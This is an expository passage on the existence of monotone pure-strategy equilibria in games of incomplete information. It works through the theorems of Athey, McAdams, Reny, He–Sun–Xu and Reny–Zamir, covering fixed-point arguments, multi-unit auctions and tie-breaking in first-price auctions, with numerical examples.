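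In the example with wealth, the ratio of loss to gain rises from about 0.78 at wealth 4 to 0.86 at wealth 10, which violates the condition. With logarithmic utility, the ratio falls from about 1.24 to 0.85. The player with wealth 4 then stays out against an opponent who invests with probability 1/2, while the player with wealth 10 invests. The gain in the good situation falls from about 0.56 to 0.26, so increasing differences fail, but single crossing holds. Logarithmic utility has decreasing absolute risk aversion, meaning that people become more willing to take a fixed gamble as they get richer. Quah and Strulovici use this property to extend their pricing result to certain firms that are not risk-neutral.

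With many possible situations, the average has single crossing under every distribution exactly when each pair of situations satisfies signed-ratio monotonicity. This is very demanding when a situation is a list of several opponents' types. Quah and Strulovici therefore also prove a version for several opponents that compares two lists only when one is at least as high as the other for every opponent. It requires the gain to have single crossing in all players' types jointly, with a similar ratio condition on the opponents' types, and it allows affiliated types. Choi and Smith (2017) showed that Quah and Strulovici's premise is equivalent to total positivity of order two, an older condition due to Samuel Karlin.

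#### Small mistakes

A monotone equilibrium may depend on actions that a player has no good reason to take. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (He, Sun and Xu, 2025) gives an example of a first-price auction in which bids are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Bidder 1's value is between 0 and 5, and bidder 2's is between 7 and 8. In one equilibrium, bidder 1 always bids 5 and bidder 2 always bids 6. Bidder 1 loses and pays nothing, but bidding 0 would never be worse for him and would be better if bidder 2 bid 0.

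A natural remedy is to require strategies to remain best replies when opponents make rare mistakes. But a player's expected payoff then averages his payoffs against the intended strategy and against other strategies, and this averaging can destroy single crossing. He and colleagues construct a game with two players, two actions each and independent types that meets Athey's condition, and so has a monotone equilibrium, but has none that is robust to such mistakes. They prove that a robust monotone equilibrium exists if actions are single numbers and each interim payoff satisfies a stronger condition than single crossing, namely increasing differences in a player's own action and type whenever the others use monotone strategies.

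### Actions and types with several dimensions

*Isotone Equilibrium in Games of Incomplete Information* (McAdams, 2003) extends Athey's theorem to actions and types with several components. For example, a bidder may want several units and submit a bid for each. Actions and types are ordered component by component, so many pairs are not comparable. Single crossing does not restrict a player's choice between two actions that are not comparable.

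For example, a shopkeeper of type t can open in the morning, in the evening, at both times or not at all. Mornings earn 1 and evenings earn 2t, but opening at both times requires an assistant who costs 2, so it earns 2t − 1. The gain from adding an opening period never falls with t, so single crossing holds. But types below 1/2 open only in the morning and types above 1/2 open only in the evening. Neither action is higher than the other, so the strategy is not monotone.

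McAdams therefore adds a condition on how the components of an action interact. An interim payoff V is *quasi-supermodular* in a player's own action if V(x) ≥ V(x ∧ y) implies V(x ∨ y) ≥ V(y), and the second inequality is strict whenever the first is. The shop's payoff violates this condition, because opening only in the morning is better than not opening at all, but adding a morning opening to an evening one lowers earnings by 1. Quasi-supermodularity is weaker than supermodularity, and it holds automatically when actions are single numbers.

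Suppose x is a best action for type t and y is a best action for a higher type t′. Since x is at least as good as x ∧ y for t, quasi-supermodularity implies that x ∨ y is at least as good as y for t. By single crossing, the same holds for t′, so x ∨ y is a best action for t′. The higher type therefore has a best action at least as high as x.

**Theorem (McAdams).** Suppose each player's action set is a finite sublattice of a Euclidean space and types are multidimensional and atomless. Suppose also that, whenever the others use monotone strategies, each player's interim payoff is quasi-supermodular in his own action and has single crossing in his own action and type. Then the game has a monotone pure-strategy equilibrium.

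A sublattice contains the componentwise maximum and minimum of any two of its members. McAdams shows that his two conditions hold in supermodular and log-supermodular games with affiliated types. The weaker condition does not guarantee a sensible equilibrium. He and colleagues construct a game that satisfies both conditions and even has increasing differences in own action and type, but in every monotone equilibrium some types choose weakly dominated actions, as bidder 1 does in the auction above. Supermodular payoffs together with increasing differences rule this out.

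With two-dimensional types, a few jump points are no longer enough to describe a strategy. If a player invests when t₁ + t₂ is above 1, the cutoff for t₁ is 1 − t₂, which depends on t₂. We can still average this cutoff with a constant cutoff of 1/2. The result is 3/4 − t₂/2, which also falls with t₂ and so gives a monotone strategy. But the set of strategies is now infinite-dimensional, so McAdams uses Glicksberg's theorem instead of Kakutani's. Reny notes that McAdams also assumes a joint density that is positive everywhere.

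Reny's example of the actions (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1) and (1, 1) shows why the action set must be a sublattice for this approach. The maximum of any two actions is available, but the minimum of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is not. With types in [0,1], a monotone strategy can only switch to (1, 1), because the other three actions are not comparable, so it is described by one of those three starting actions and a jump point. Apart from changes at single types, the set of strategies has the shape of three line segments that meet at the strategy of always choosing (1, 1). Removing that point leaves three pieces, whereas removing one point from a convex set leaves at most two. No continuous relabelling can therefore make the set of strategies convex, so neither Kakutani's nor Glicksberg's theorem applies directly.

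## What if best-reply sets are not convex?

In Reny's four-action example, the monotone strategies form three segments that meet at the strategy of always choosing (1, 1). This set is not convex, but we can shrink it to the meeting point by sliding every strategy along its own segment. Reny's existence theorem requires only this weaker property, called contractibility. Its proof replaces the theorems of Kakutani and Glicksberg with a fixed-point theorem that Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery published in 1946.

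### A fixed-point theorem for contractible sets

A set X is contractible if there is a continuous function h(τ, x), for τ between 0 and 1, that stays in X, starts at h(0, x) = x and ends at the same point h(1, x) = x₀ for every x. Every convex set is contractible, because each point can move to x₀ in a straight line. A plus sign is contractible but not convex. A set of two separate points is not contractible, because neither point can move continuously to the other without leaving the set.

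The theorem also restricts the space of strategies as a whole. A retraction of a space Y onto a subset X is a continuous map from Y to X that leaves every point of X where it is. A metric space X is an *absolute retract* if such a map exists whenever X is a closed subset of a larger metric space Y. Closed convex subsets of Euclidean space are absolute retracts, and so is the plus sign. A circle is not, because no continuous map from a disc to its boundary circle leaves every point of the boundary where it is.

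Retractions extend fixed-point theorems from convex sets to absolute retracts. Suppose f is a continuous function from a compact absolute retract X to itself. Embed X in a compact convex set Y, and let r be a retraction of Y onto X. The function that sends y to f(r(y)) is a continuous map from Y to itself, so by the theorems of Brouwer and Schauder it has a fixed point y = f(r(y)). This point lies in X because f takes values in X. Therefore r(y) = y, and f(y) = y.

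Best-reply maps can return a whole set of strategies, so Reny uses the following corollary of the 1946 result.

**Theorem (Eilenberg and Montgomery).** Let X be a nonempty compact metric space that is an absolute retract, and let F assign to each x in X a nonempty contractible subset F(x) of X. If F has a closed graph, then some x in X belongs to F(x).

To see why the sets F(x) must be contractible, let X be the interval [0,1], and let F(x) be {1} for x below 1/2, {0} for x above 1/2, and {0, 1} at x = 1/2. The graph is closed, but no x belongs to F(x).

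### Shrinking a set of best replies

Suppose a player's type is uniform on [0,1] and he can choose 0, 1 or 2. Against some strategy of his opponent, his best actions are as follows.

| Type | Best actions |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 and 2 |
| Above 0.6 | 2 |

The strategies with jump points (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6) are both best replies. Their average, (0.4, 0.5), is not, because types between 0.4 and 0.5 would choose 1, which is not optimal for them. Athey's argument uses single crossing to rule this out, but single crossing fails here because type 0.3 is indifferent between 0 and 1, while the higher type 0.5 strictly prefers 0.

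The monotone best replies are the strategies with jump points (c, 0.4), for c between 0.2 and 0.4, and those with jump points (d, d), for d between 0.4 and 0.6. In the plane, these jump points form two segments that meet at (0.4, 0.4). This set is not convex, but it is contractible.

Reny shrinks such a set without using its shape. Let s̄ be the largest monotone best reply, which here has jump points (0.2, 0.4). For any other monotone best reply s, define

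h(τ, s)(t) = s(t) if t ≤ 1 − τ, and s̄(t) if t > 1 − τ.

As τ rises from 0 to 1, the highest types switch to s̄ first and the lowest types switch last. If s has jump points (0.6, 0.6), the strategy changes as follows.

| τ | Types that have switched | Jump points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 0.4 | Above 0.6 | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 0.5 | Above 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.6 | Above 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) |
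| 0.7 | Above 0.3 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| 0.8 | Above 0.2 | (0.2, 0.4) |

Every strategy along the way is a best reply, because each type uses either its action under s or its action under s̄, and both are best for that type. It is also monotone, because s̄ is at least as high as s, so the action can only rise at the type where the player changes from s to s̄. Switching the lowest types first would break monotonicity. If types up to 0.5 used s̄ and the rest used s, type 0.45 would choose 2 and type 0.55 would choose 0.

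Atomless types matter for the remaining requirement, continuity. Reny measures the distance between two strategies by the average difference between their actions. Raising τ by 0.01 changes the actions of types with total probability 0.01, so it moves the strategy by at most 0.02. If type 0.5 alone had probability 0.25, the strategy would jump by 0.5 when that type switched from action 0 to action 2.

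When types have several dimensions, Reny needs a rule for the order in which they switch. He constructs a function Φ from types to [0,1] that never falls as the type rises and takes each value with probability zero. If types have a density on a square, Φ can be the average of the two coordinates. Types with Φ above 1 − τ switch first.

### Reny's theorem

The argument does not use single crossing, because it compares actions only for one type at a time. The theorem assumes that a monotone best reply exists, and single crossing can help to show this.

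**Theorem (Reny).** Suppose that every player's types, actions and payoffs satisfy the following conditions:

- Types have a measurable partial order and an atomless distribution. Some countable list of types has the property that every set of types with positive probability contains two types with a listed type between them.
- The action set is a compact metric space. Any two actions have a join, and limits of ordered pairs of actions are ordered. In addition, either the action set and its order are convex, or any set of actions close to a given action has a join close to that action.
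- Payoffs are bounded, measurable in actions and types together, and continuous in actions.
- Whenever the others use monotone strategies, the player has a monotone best reply, and the join of any two of his monotone best replies is also a best reply.

Then the game has an equilibrium in monotone pure strategies.

The condition on actions holds for every finite set in which any two actions have a join, and for every compact set of vectors that contains the componentwise maximum of any two of its members. Actions may also be functions, as in a share auction where each bidder submits a demand schedule.

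For types in [0,1], the rational numbers can serve as the countable list. The condition fails if types are spread along a downward-sloping line in a square, with the usual componentwise order. No two of those types are comparable, so every strategy is monotone, including strategies that alternate like the digit strategies in the investment game. Helly's theorem could then not be used to find convergent subsequences.

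The condition on joins guarantees a largest best reply, towards which the set of best replies can be shrunk. It holds automatically when actions are numbers, since the larger of two best actions is one of them, but it can fail when actions have several components. Suppose a shop of any type earns 1 if it opens only in the morning or only in the evening, and 0 otherwise. Neither of these two actions is larger than the other, so a monotone best reply must choose the same one for every type. The set of monotone best replies therefore consists of two separate points, and their join, opening at both times, earns 0.

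#### How the proof fits together

1. Reny generalises Helly's theorem to partially ordered types and actions. Every sequence of monotone strategies therefore has a subsequence that converges at almost every type, and the set of monotone strategies is compact.
2. This set is also an absolute retract. If joins are continuous, any two monotone strategies f and g are connected by a path through their join. Types switch from f to the join, starting with the highest, and then from the join to g, starting with the lowest.
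3. Expected payoffs converge along such sequences, as in the earlier argument for limits of monotone grid equilibria, so the best-reply map has a closed graph.
4. The shrinking argument shows that the sets of monotone best replies are contractible, and the theorem of Eilenberg and Montgomery gives a fixed point. No player can gain by switching to a strategy that is not monotone, because by assumption some monotone strategy is a best reply among all strategies.

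In the four-action example, with actions (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the path in step 2 runs along one segment from "always (1, 0)" to "always (1, 1)" and along another from there to "always (0, 1)". Suppose that (1/2, 1/2) earns 0 and the other three actions earn 1. The best replies are then the strategies on these two segments. Averaging the actions of "always (1, 0)" and "always (0, 1)" gives "always (1/2, 1/2)", which is the worst strategy. The shrinking argument instead moves both of these best replies to "always (1, 1)".

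#### Which assumptions disappear

The proof never averages two best replies, so payoffs need not be concave and action sets need not be convex. It also uses no derivatives, although Reny offers a corollary with easy-to-check conditions on second derivatives. Each pair of actions needs a join but not a meet, so the theorem allows action sets like the one in the four-action example. Information need not be absolutely continuous, because the convergence of monotone strategies depends only on each player's own type distribution.

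Reny lists three ways to verify the condition on monotone best replies when the other conditions hold. The most demanding requires actions to form a lattice and interim payoffs to satisfy weaker versions of single crossing and quasi-supermodularity, without the clauses about strict preference. This covers the games of Athey and McAdams. A less demanding way is to show that if a is best for a type t and a′ is best for a higher type t′, then the join of a and a′ is best for t′. The third is to check the condition directly. Only the third works in the example with actions 0, 1 and 2, because action 1 is best for type 0.3 and action 0 is best for type 0.5, but their join, 1, is not best for type 0.5. Reny reports that he and Shmuel Zamir found monotone best replies without single crossing in first-price auctions where bidders have different finite sets of bids.

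### Choosing the order on types

Athey and McAdams compare types by the size of their components. Reny's theorem works with any order that meets the conditions above, so we can choose one that fits the economics of the game.

#### Auctions for several units

In a uniform-price auction for m identical units, each bidder submits a bid for each unit he wants. The m highest bids win, and every winner pays the highest losing bid for each unit he wins. *On the failure of monotonicity in uniform-price auctions* (McAdams, 2007) shows that if bidders are risk-averse or their values are correlated, a bidder who values every unit more may bid less for some units in equilibrium.

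A game that He and colleagues adapted from one of McAdams's examples shows how risk aversion can cause this. Two units are for sale, and bids are whole numbers from 0 to 5. Bidder 1 values each unit at t, which is between 3 and 5, and does not care about surplus beyond 4.5. Bidder 2 wants one unit. Suppose bidder 2 bids 2 with probability 0.95 and 4 with probability 0.05. If bidder 1 bids (1, 0), he always gets one unit for free. If he bids (3, 3), he usually gets both units at a price of 2, but sometimes gets only one at a price of 3.

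| Value t | Expected utility from (1, 0) | Expected utility from (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.24 |
| 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.365 |

Single crossing fails because the bidder with value 4.2 competes for both units, while the bidder with value 4.8 is satisfied with one free unit and does not risk paying for it.

More generally, a risk-averse bidder who values the first unit more has less to gain, in utility, from a second unit. He then has more reason to lower his second bid in order to pay less for the first unit. Reny's solution is to count a type as higher only if the value of the second unit rises enough to offset this effect. With two units worth at most 1 each, let u be the utility function and define

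α = u′(−2)/u′(2) − 1.

The number α compares the marginal utility of money at the lowest and highest possible surplus. A type (t₁′, t₂′) is higher than (t₁, t₂) if t₁′ ≥ t₁ and t₂′ − t₂ ≥ α(t₁′ − t₁). For example, if α = 0.5, the type (0.7, 0.4) is higher than (0.5, 0.3), but (0.7, 0.35) is not comparable with it. With more units, the value of each additional unit must rise by at least α times the sum of the rises in the values of the earlier units. A risk-neutral bidder has α = 0, which gives the usual order.

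To see why single crossing holds under this order, suppose that a high bid wins both units at a price p and a low bid wins one unit at a price p′. The gain from bidding high is

u(t₁ + t₂ − 2p) − u(t₁ − p′).

Let the values rise by d₁ and d₂, with d₂ ≥ αd₁. The first term rises by at least u′(2)(d₁ + d₂), which is at least u′(2)(1 + α)d₁ = u′(−2)d₁. The second term rises by at most u′(−2)d₁, so the gain cannot fall.

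Reny concludes that an equilibrium exists in which higher types, in this order, bid at least as much for every unit. He assumes independent types, finitely many possible bids and, in the simplest case, that each bidder knows his own values. This is consistent with McAdams's finding, because a bidder whose first value rises a lot and whose second value rises only a little may still lower his second bid. The theorem does not cover the game with the 4.5 limit, because it requires marginal utility to be positive everywhere and each bidder's list of values to have a density. Bidder 1's two values are always equal, so his list has no density.

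A uniform-price auction always has equilibria in which one bidder bids very high for every unit and the others bid zero, so we would learn little from a proof that some equilibrium exists. Reny excludes these equilibria with a version of his theorem that restricts players to a subset of strategies. The subset must contain the join of any two of its members, the limit of any convergent sequence of members, and any strategy that follows one member for some types and another for the rest. These requirements are met by the set of strategies in which no bid exceeds the smallest permitted bid at or above the bidder's value for that unit.

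In a discriminatory auction, where each winner pays his own bids, even weak quasi-supermodularity can fail. Raising the first bid lowers the surplus from the first unit, which makes a second unit more valuable to a risk-averse bidder. If he bids his full value for the second unit, he earns nothing from winning it, and this reason for a high first bid disappears. A bidder may therefore want to lower one bid when he raises the other. Reny shows that if bidders' risk aversion does not change with wealth, the join of a lower type's best bids and a higher type's best bids is best for the higher type. That is enough for a monotone equilibrium to exist under the same order on types.

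#### Price competition

In Reny's next example, each firm knows its own production cost c and a number x that contains information about demand. The firms fall into two groups, and products in the same group are substitutes, but products in different groups need not be. A firm wants to charge more when its cost is higher, provided its rivals' prices rise with their costs. A higher x could raise or lower the price a firm wants to charge, because news that is good for one product may be bad for another.

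The set of all strategies in which the price rises with c and depends on x in any way is not compact in any useful sense, because these strategies can alternate ever faster as x changes. Reny instead orders types by both c and x, counting (c′, x′) as higher than (c, x) if x′ − x lies between 0 and α(c′ − c). He chooses α small enough that the effect of the higher cost always outweighs the effect of the change in x. If α = 0.5, for example, a type whose cost is higher by 0.2 and whose x is higher by 0.1 is a higher type, but if x is higher by 0.15, the two types are not comparable.

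Best replies are monotone in this order, so the game has a pure equilibrium. Two types with the same x are comparable, so each firm's price never falls as its cost rises. The bound α comes from assumptions about the derivatives of demand, so this application uses smoothness even though the theorem does not.

Milgrom and Weber's theorem would give an equilibrium in distributional strategies here, but that equilibrium might involve randomising. A higher cost is certain to favour a higher price only when rivals use monotone strategies, so one cannot take an arbitrary equilibrium and show that it must be pure.

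#### Beyond monotone strategies

The method also extends to strategies that are not monotone. Meneghel and Tourky (2019) use it in *On the Existence of Equilibrium in Bayesian Games Without Complementarities* to find pure equilibria of other specified forms. Their examples include a first-price auction of imperfect substitutes and an all-pay auction with a non-monotone equilibrium.

### When some types have positive probability

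If some types have positive probability, there may be no pure equilibrium. Reny shows that under his other conditions there is still a monotone equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which every action a higher type uses is at least as high as every action a lower type uses. The condition on best replies must now hold whenever the other players use monotone mixed strategies.

The proof gives each type with positive probability an extra private number, uniform on [0,1], that does not affect payoffs. It orders types first by their original value and then by this number. The enlarged game has atomless types, so it has a monotone pure equilibrium. In the original game, a player can draw the extra number himself, which turns the pure strategy into a mixed one. Only types with positive probability need to randomise.

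In the crowding game with the four types 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, for example, type 0.5 invests if his additional number is above 0.6, so he invests with probability 0.4, as in the symmetric equilibrium found earlier. Nash's theorem also guarantees that this finite game has an equilibrium, but not one in which higher types are at least as likely to invest as lower types.

### Monotone equilibria that survive small mistakes

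Reny's restriction on bids removes implausible equilibria from one kind of auction. More generally, He and colleagues remove such equilibria by requiring robustness to rare mistakes. With finitely many actions, they call a pure-strategy equilibrium *perfect* if it is the limit of strategies in which every type takes every action with positive probability and, for almost every type, the equilibrium action is a best reply to these strategies once the mistakes are small enough. This rules out weakly dominated actions. With a continuum of actions, the equilibrium action need only be close to a best reply, and the definition rules out only actions that are not limits of undominated ones.

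**Theorem (He, Sun and Xu).** Suppose that Reny's conditions on types and payoffs hold, and that action sets are compact lattices that satisfy similar conditions. Suppose also that, whenever the other players use monotone strategies, each player's interim payoff is supermodular in his own action and has increasing differences in his own action and type. Then the game has a perfect equilibrium in monotone strategies.

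The proof changes the game so that each player takes his intended action with probability 1 − 1/m and a random action otherwise. The random action has the same distribution for every type, so each possible mistake amounts to a constant strategy, which is monotone. A player's interim payoff in the changed game is therefore a weighted average of his payoffs against monotone strategies. Averaging preserves increasing differences and supermodularity, so Reny's theorem gives a monotone equilibrium for every m. As m grows, a subsequence of these equilibria converges at almost every type, and the limit is a perfect equilibrium.

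This averaging is what destroys single crossing in the authors' two-action game. Suppose that player 2 uses action 1 up to the cutoff x and action 2 above it. Player 1's gain from choosing action 2 instead of action 1 is then

(7/4 − 2x)(1 + x/6 − 2t₁/3).

The second factor is always positive, so all types of player 1 prefer the same action and single crossing holds. In the only monotone equilibrium, player 2's cutoff is 7/8, which leaves every type of player 1 indifferent, and player 1's cutoff is 4/5. Player 1's gain from action 2 rises with his type at the rate 1/6 if player 2 chooses action 1, and falls at the rate 7/6 if player 2 chooses action 2. These effects cancel only because player 2 chooses action 2 with probability exactly 1/8. If player 2 makes small mistakes and some type of player 1 is still indifferent, the types below it prefer action 2 and the types above it prefer action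 1, which reverses the equilibrium pattern.

Their game that satisfies McAdams's conditions fails for a different reason. Each player chooses a pair of zeros and ones, and player 1's only undominated actions are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Because these are not comparable, player 1 must always choose the same one in any undominated monotone strategy. If he always chooses (0, 1), player 2 replies with (0, 1). Player 1 then prefers (1, 0), player 2 replies with (0, 0), and player 1 switches back to (0, 1). Reny's theorem for restricted sets of strategies does not apply, because the join of player 1's two undominated monotone strategies is always to choose (1, 1), which is dominated.

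The auction with the 4.5 limit has a monotone equilibrium but no perfect one. Bidder 2's value is uniform between 0 and 2, and he bids 1 if it is below 2/3 and 2 otherwise. Bidder 1's value is uniform between 3 and 5, and he bids (1, 0) if it is below 3.5 and (3, 3) otherwise. Against these bids, types of bidder 1 above 4.5 are indifferent between (1, 0) and (3, 3), since both give them a surplus of at least 4.5. If bidder 2 might bid 3 or more by mistake, however unlikely, these types strictly prefer (1, 0), so the highest types would bid less than those in the middle. For Reny's uniform-price auction with risk-averse bidders and private values, He and colleagues prove that a perfect monotone equilibrium exists under Reny's order on types, if every list of values is possible.

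## What happens when payoffs jump, as in auctions?

In an auction, a tiny increase in a bid can turn a loss into a win. Milgrom and Weber's theorem and Reny's general theorem both need payoffs that are continuous in actions, so neither covers an auction in which bidders can bid any amount. Most existence proofs for auctions start with a finite grid of bids, where an equilibrium exists, then refine the grid and show that ties disappear in the limit. If ties do not disappear, the auction may have no equilibrium under the usual rule of breaking ties at random.

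### A first-price auction with two bidders

Suppose two bidders have independent private values, uniform on [0,1]. The higher bid wins, the winner pays his own bid, and a coin toss settles ties. If the rival bids half her value, her bid is uniform between 0 and 1/2, so a bid b of at most 1/2 wins with probability 2b. A bidder with value v then expects

(v − b) × 2b = v²/2 − 2(b − v/2)².

The expected payoff is largest at b = v/2. A bid above 1/2 costs more than a bid of 1/2 and wins no more often, so bidding half one's value is an equilibrium. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) uses the same guess-and-check method for n bidders and gives the equilibrium bid as (n − 1)v/n, so ten bidders each bid 90% of their value.

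### How ties break the existence proofs

Suppose a bidder's value is 0.8 and his rival bids 0.3. He earns 0 by bidding 0.29, 0.25 on average by bidding 0.3, and 0.49 by bidding 0.31. In the equilibrium above, the rival makes each particular bid with probability zero, so the bidder's expected payoff is continuous in his own bid despite this jump.

If the rival instead bids 0.3 whatever her value, a bidder with value 0.8 can earn 0.49 by bidding 0.31 or 0.499 by bidding 0.301, but never 0.5. He has no best reply, so the best-reply map is not defined at this strategy and Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

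Jumps also mean that a limit of equilibria need not be an equilibrium. Suppose everyone in a first-price auction knows that one bidder's value is 1 and the other's is 2, and bids must be multiples of 0.01. In one equilibrium, the first bids 0.99 and the second bids 1. The second bidder earns 1, and if she matched the rival's 0.99 she would win only half the time. As the grid becomes finer, both bids converge to 1. But if both bid exactly 1, the second bidder wins only half the time and would rather bid slightly more. Athey cites an example by Fullerton and McAfee of a game that has a pure equilibrium with every finite set of actions but none with a continuum.

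### From a grid of bids to all bids

Athey's theorem for finitely many actions applies directly when bids lie on a finite grid, provided that single crossing holds. With independent private values, a bidder of type t who bids b expects (t − b)P(b), where P(b) is the probability of winning. The ratio of the expected payoff from a higher bid b′ to that from b depends on t only through (t − b′)/(t − b), which rises with t. For bids of 0.3 and 0.4, this factor is 2/3 when t = 0.6 and 4/5 when t = 0.8. Single crossing therefore holds whatever the rivals do.

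*On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (2024) adapts the proof to bidders whose values come from the same continuous distribution, and shows that an auction with bids on a grid has a monotone pure equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. With two bidders, uniform values and bids in multiples of 0.25, types below 1/3 bid 0 and the others bid 0.25. Type 1/3 is indifferent because bidding 0 earns 1/3 × 1/6 and bidding 0.25 earns 1/12 × 2/3, both equal to 1/18. Ties are common, but no type gains by raising its bid to avoid them, because the higher price offsets the better chance of winning. With multiples of 0.1, one equilibrium has jumps at values of about 0.146, 0.316, 0.545 and 0.667, and every type's bid is within 0.1 of half its value.

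#### Ruling out ties in the limit

By Helly's theorem, some sequence of monotone equilibria on finer and finer bid grids converges for almost every type. Athey must then show that, in the limit, bidders tie for the winning bid with probability zero.

Suppose two bidders both bid b with positive probability in the limit. On a fine enough grid, almost all of the types that bid b in the limit bid within a small distance d of b. A bidder with one of these types could raise his bid by about 2d and beat nearly all of the rival's types in this group. The extra cost is close to zero, but his probability of winning rises by an amount that does not shrink with d. He would therefore change his bid, which contradicts the assumption that the grid strategies are an equilibrium.

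The argument assumes that the bidder wants to win more often, which takes two further steps to justify. When the object's value depends on the rivals' information, the extra wins must not indicate that the object is worth less. Athey therefore holds the price fixed and assumes that the expected gain from winning at that price, given that a bid of b would have won, does not fall as b rises. A bidder might also choose a bid on the grid only because it never wins, in which case his bid doesn't show that he wants the object at that price. To rule this out, Athey first forces a small share of each player's lowest types to stay out, so that every bid wins with some probability, and then lets that share shrink to zero.

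**Theorem (Athey).** Suppose that

- types have a bounded joint density, and the range of each player's possible types does not depend on the others' types;
- payoffs from winning and from losing are bounded and continuous, and players can stay out and earn 0;
- the gain from winning strictly rises with a player's own type and falls with his bid at no less than some fixed rate, and very high bids are never worthwhile;
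- whenever the others use monotone strategies, a player's expected gain from winning at any fixed price, given that a bid of b would have won, strictly rises with his type and does not fall as b rises;
- single crossing holds.

Then the auction has an equilibrium in monotone pure strategies, with a finite grid or an interval of bids.

Bidders may have different value distributions, attitudes to risk and reserve prices (minimum acceptable bids). Athey shows that the conditions hold in first-price auctions with affiliated private values if bidders are not too fond of risk, meaning that log utility is concave. They also hold if signals are independent and each bidder's value rises with everyone's signals in a suitable way, or if risk-averse or risk-neutral bidders receive conditionally independent signals about a common value. When signals are affiliated in a general way and a bidder's value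 may depend on the others' information, her result covers only two bidders.

### Several different bidders with correlated information

Reny and Zamir (2004), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, extend the existence result to any number of bidders in that last case.

**Theorem (Reny and Zamir).** Suppose that bidders receive affiliated signals in [0,1] with a joint density that is positive everywhere. Suppose also that each bidder's payoff from winning is bounded for each bid, continuous in his bid, strictly increasing in his own signal, nondecreasing in the others' signals, and negative for very high bids. Finally, suppose that the change in this payoff from raising his bid is nondecreasing in all signals. Then the first-price auction has an equilibrium in monotone pure strategies.

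The condition on higher payments holds automatically for a risk-neutral bidder who pays his bid. It also holds for a risk-averse one whose value for the object never falls as signals rise.

#### Why single crossing fails at ties

Athey's theorem does not cover this case because single crossing can fail. Reny and Zamir give an example with three bidders. The object is worth 336 to bidder 1 if bidder 2's signal is high and nothing otherwise. Bidders 2 and 3 each bid 0 when their signal is low and 120 when it is high. Bidder 2's signal is equally likely to be low or high. So is bidder 3's when bidder 1's signal is low, but when bidder 1's signal is high, bidder 3's is twice as likely to be high as low. Bidder 1's expected payoffs are as follows:

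| Bidder 1's signal | Bid 0 | Bid 120 | Bid 167 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| High | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bidder 1 bids 167 with a low signal and 120 with a high one. With a high signal, he expects bidder 3 to bid 120 more often. If he also bids 120, he ties more often and wins the worthless object less often, which makes the lower bid more attractive.

Single crossing can also fail between two bids that both lose money on average. In the other example, bids of 5 and 6 both lose 1 at a low signal, but at a high signal they lose 2/3 and 5/6, so a bidder who was indifferent at the low signal prefers the lower bid at the high one. This failure is harmless, because a bidder who can stay out never makes either bid in equilibrium.

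Reny and Zamir prove that single crossing holds between two bids if neither ties for the win with positive probability and the one the bidder weakly prefers at his initial signal does not lose money. They then choose grids on which no two bidders share a bid. For example, one bidder might bid in whole cents and another in whole cents plus half a cent. Ties cannot occur on such grids, so Athey's argument with jump points gives a monotone equilibrium on each.

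#### Random tie-breaking in the limit

Ties could still appear in the limit, and winning more of them is not always an advantage. A tie with one rival is worse news about the object than a tie with four. In a random draw, a bidder already wins half of the ties with one rival but only a fifth of those with four. Bidding slightly more wins the rest, so it adds a larger share of the ties that are good news. Reny and Zamir use this to show that if a tied bid does not lose money, a slightly higher bid earns at least about as much. They then show that ties at the winning bid have probability zero in the limit.

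Other tie-breaking rules lack this property. Suppose two bidders have independent signals, uniform on [0,1], and each values the object at the other's signal. If ties go to the bidder who values the object more, it is an equilibrium for both to always bid 1/2. A bidder with signal s then wins when the other signal is above s and earns s(1 − s)/2 on average, while any other bid earns at most 0.

#### Limits of the theorem

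The theorem does not extend to signals with several dimensions. In an example by Reny and Zamir, bidder 1 values the object at 6 and sees a public signal about his two rivals, who have identical values and therefore bid them in full. When the public signal is low, the rivals' common bid is uniform on [0,1] ∪ [2,3], and bidder 1's best bid is 3. When it is high, the upper half of these bids moves to 7, which bidder 1 would lose money by beating, so he bids 1. His bid falls as his signal rises, and this is the only equilibrium outcome. The example uses discrete and perfectly correlated signals, but Reny and Zamir conjecture that nearby examples with a joint density also lack a monotone equilibrium.

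Their existence result also fails for second-price auctions (where the winner pays the second-highest bid) if one excludes dominated strategies. For first-price auctions, *On Monotone Approximate And Exact Equilibria Of An Asymmetric First-Price Auction* (2019) studies existence when a bidder's value need not strictly rise with his own type.

### An auction with no equilibrium under a coin toss

Reny and Zamir assume that higher signals of the others never lower a bidder's value. Without this assumption, a first-price auction may have no equilibrium at all. Matthew Jackson, Leo Simon, Jeroen Swinkels and William Zame showed in 2002 how the usual tie-breaking rule can rule out an equilibrium. The following example is of their kind. Two bidders have independent types, uniform on [0,1], and the object is worth

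5 + tᵢ − 4tⱼ

to bidder i when the other's type is tⱼ. A coin toss decides ties.

1. Ties have probability zero in any equilibrium. If a bidder of type t ties at b with rival types that average s, the object is worth 5 + t − 4s to him in these ties. If this is above b, he should bid slightly more, and if it is below b, he should bid slightly less or stay out. It equals b for only one value of t, so almost every type in the tie would rather move.
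2. The highest bid is at least 3. Without ties, the lowest bids almost never win, so some types earn almost nothing. Any type t could bid just above the highest bid B, win every time and earn about 3 + t − B. If B were below 3, every type could earn a positive amount in this way.
3. The highest bid cannot be 3 or more. Higher types gain more from winning, so they bid more. By bidding slightly less than B, a bidder would give up only wins against rivals with types near 1. The object is worth at most about 2 in those cases, so he would be better off without them, and he would also pay less for his other wins.

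The last two steps contradict each other, so there is no equilibrium, symmetric or not.

#### Making the tie-breaking rule part of the solution

Jackson and his co-authors propose solving for the tie-breaking rule and the strategies together, instead of fixing the rule in advance. A rule that depends only on bids may not be enough, so they also let bidders send messages about their types, which the rule can use to break ties. Bidders must be willing to report honestly. With this addition, they prove that a solution exists.

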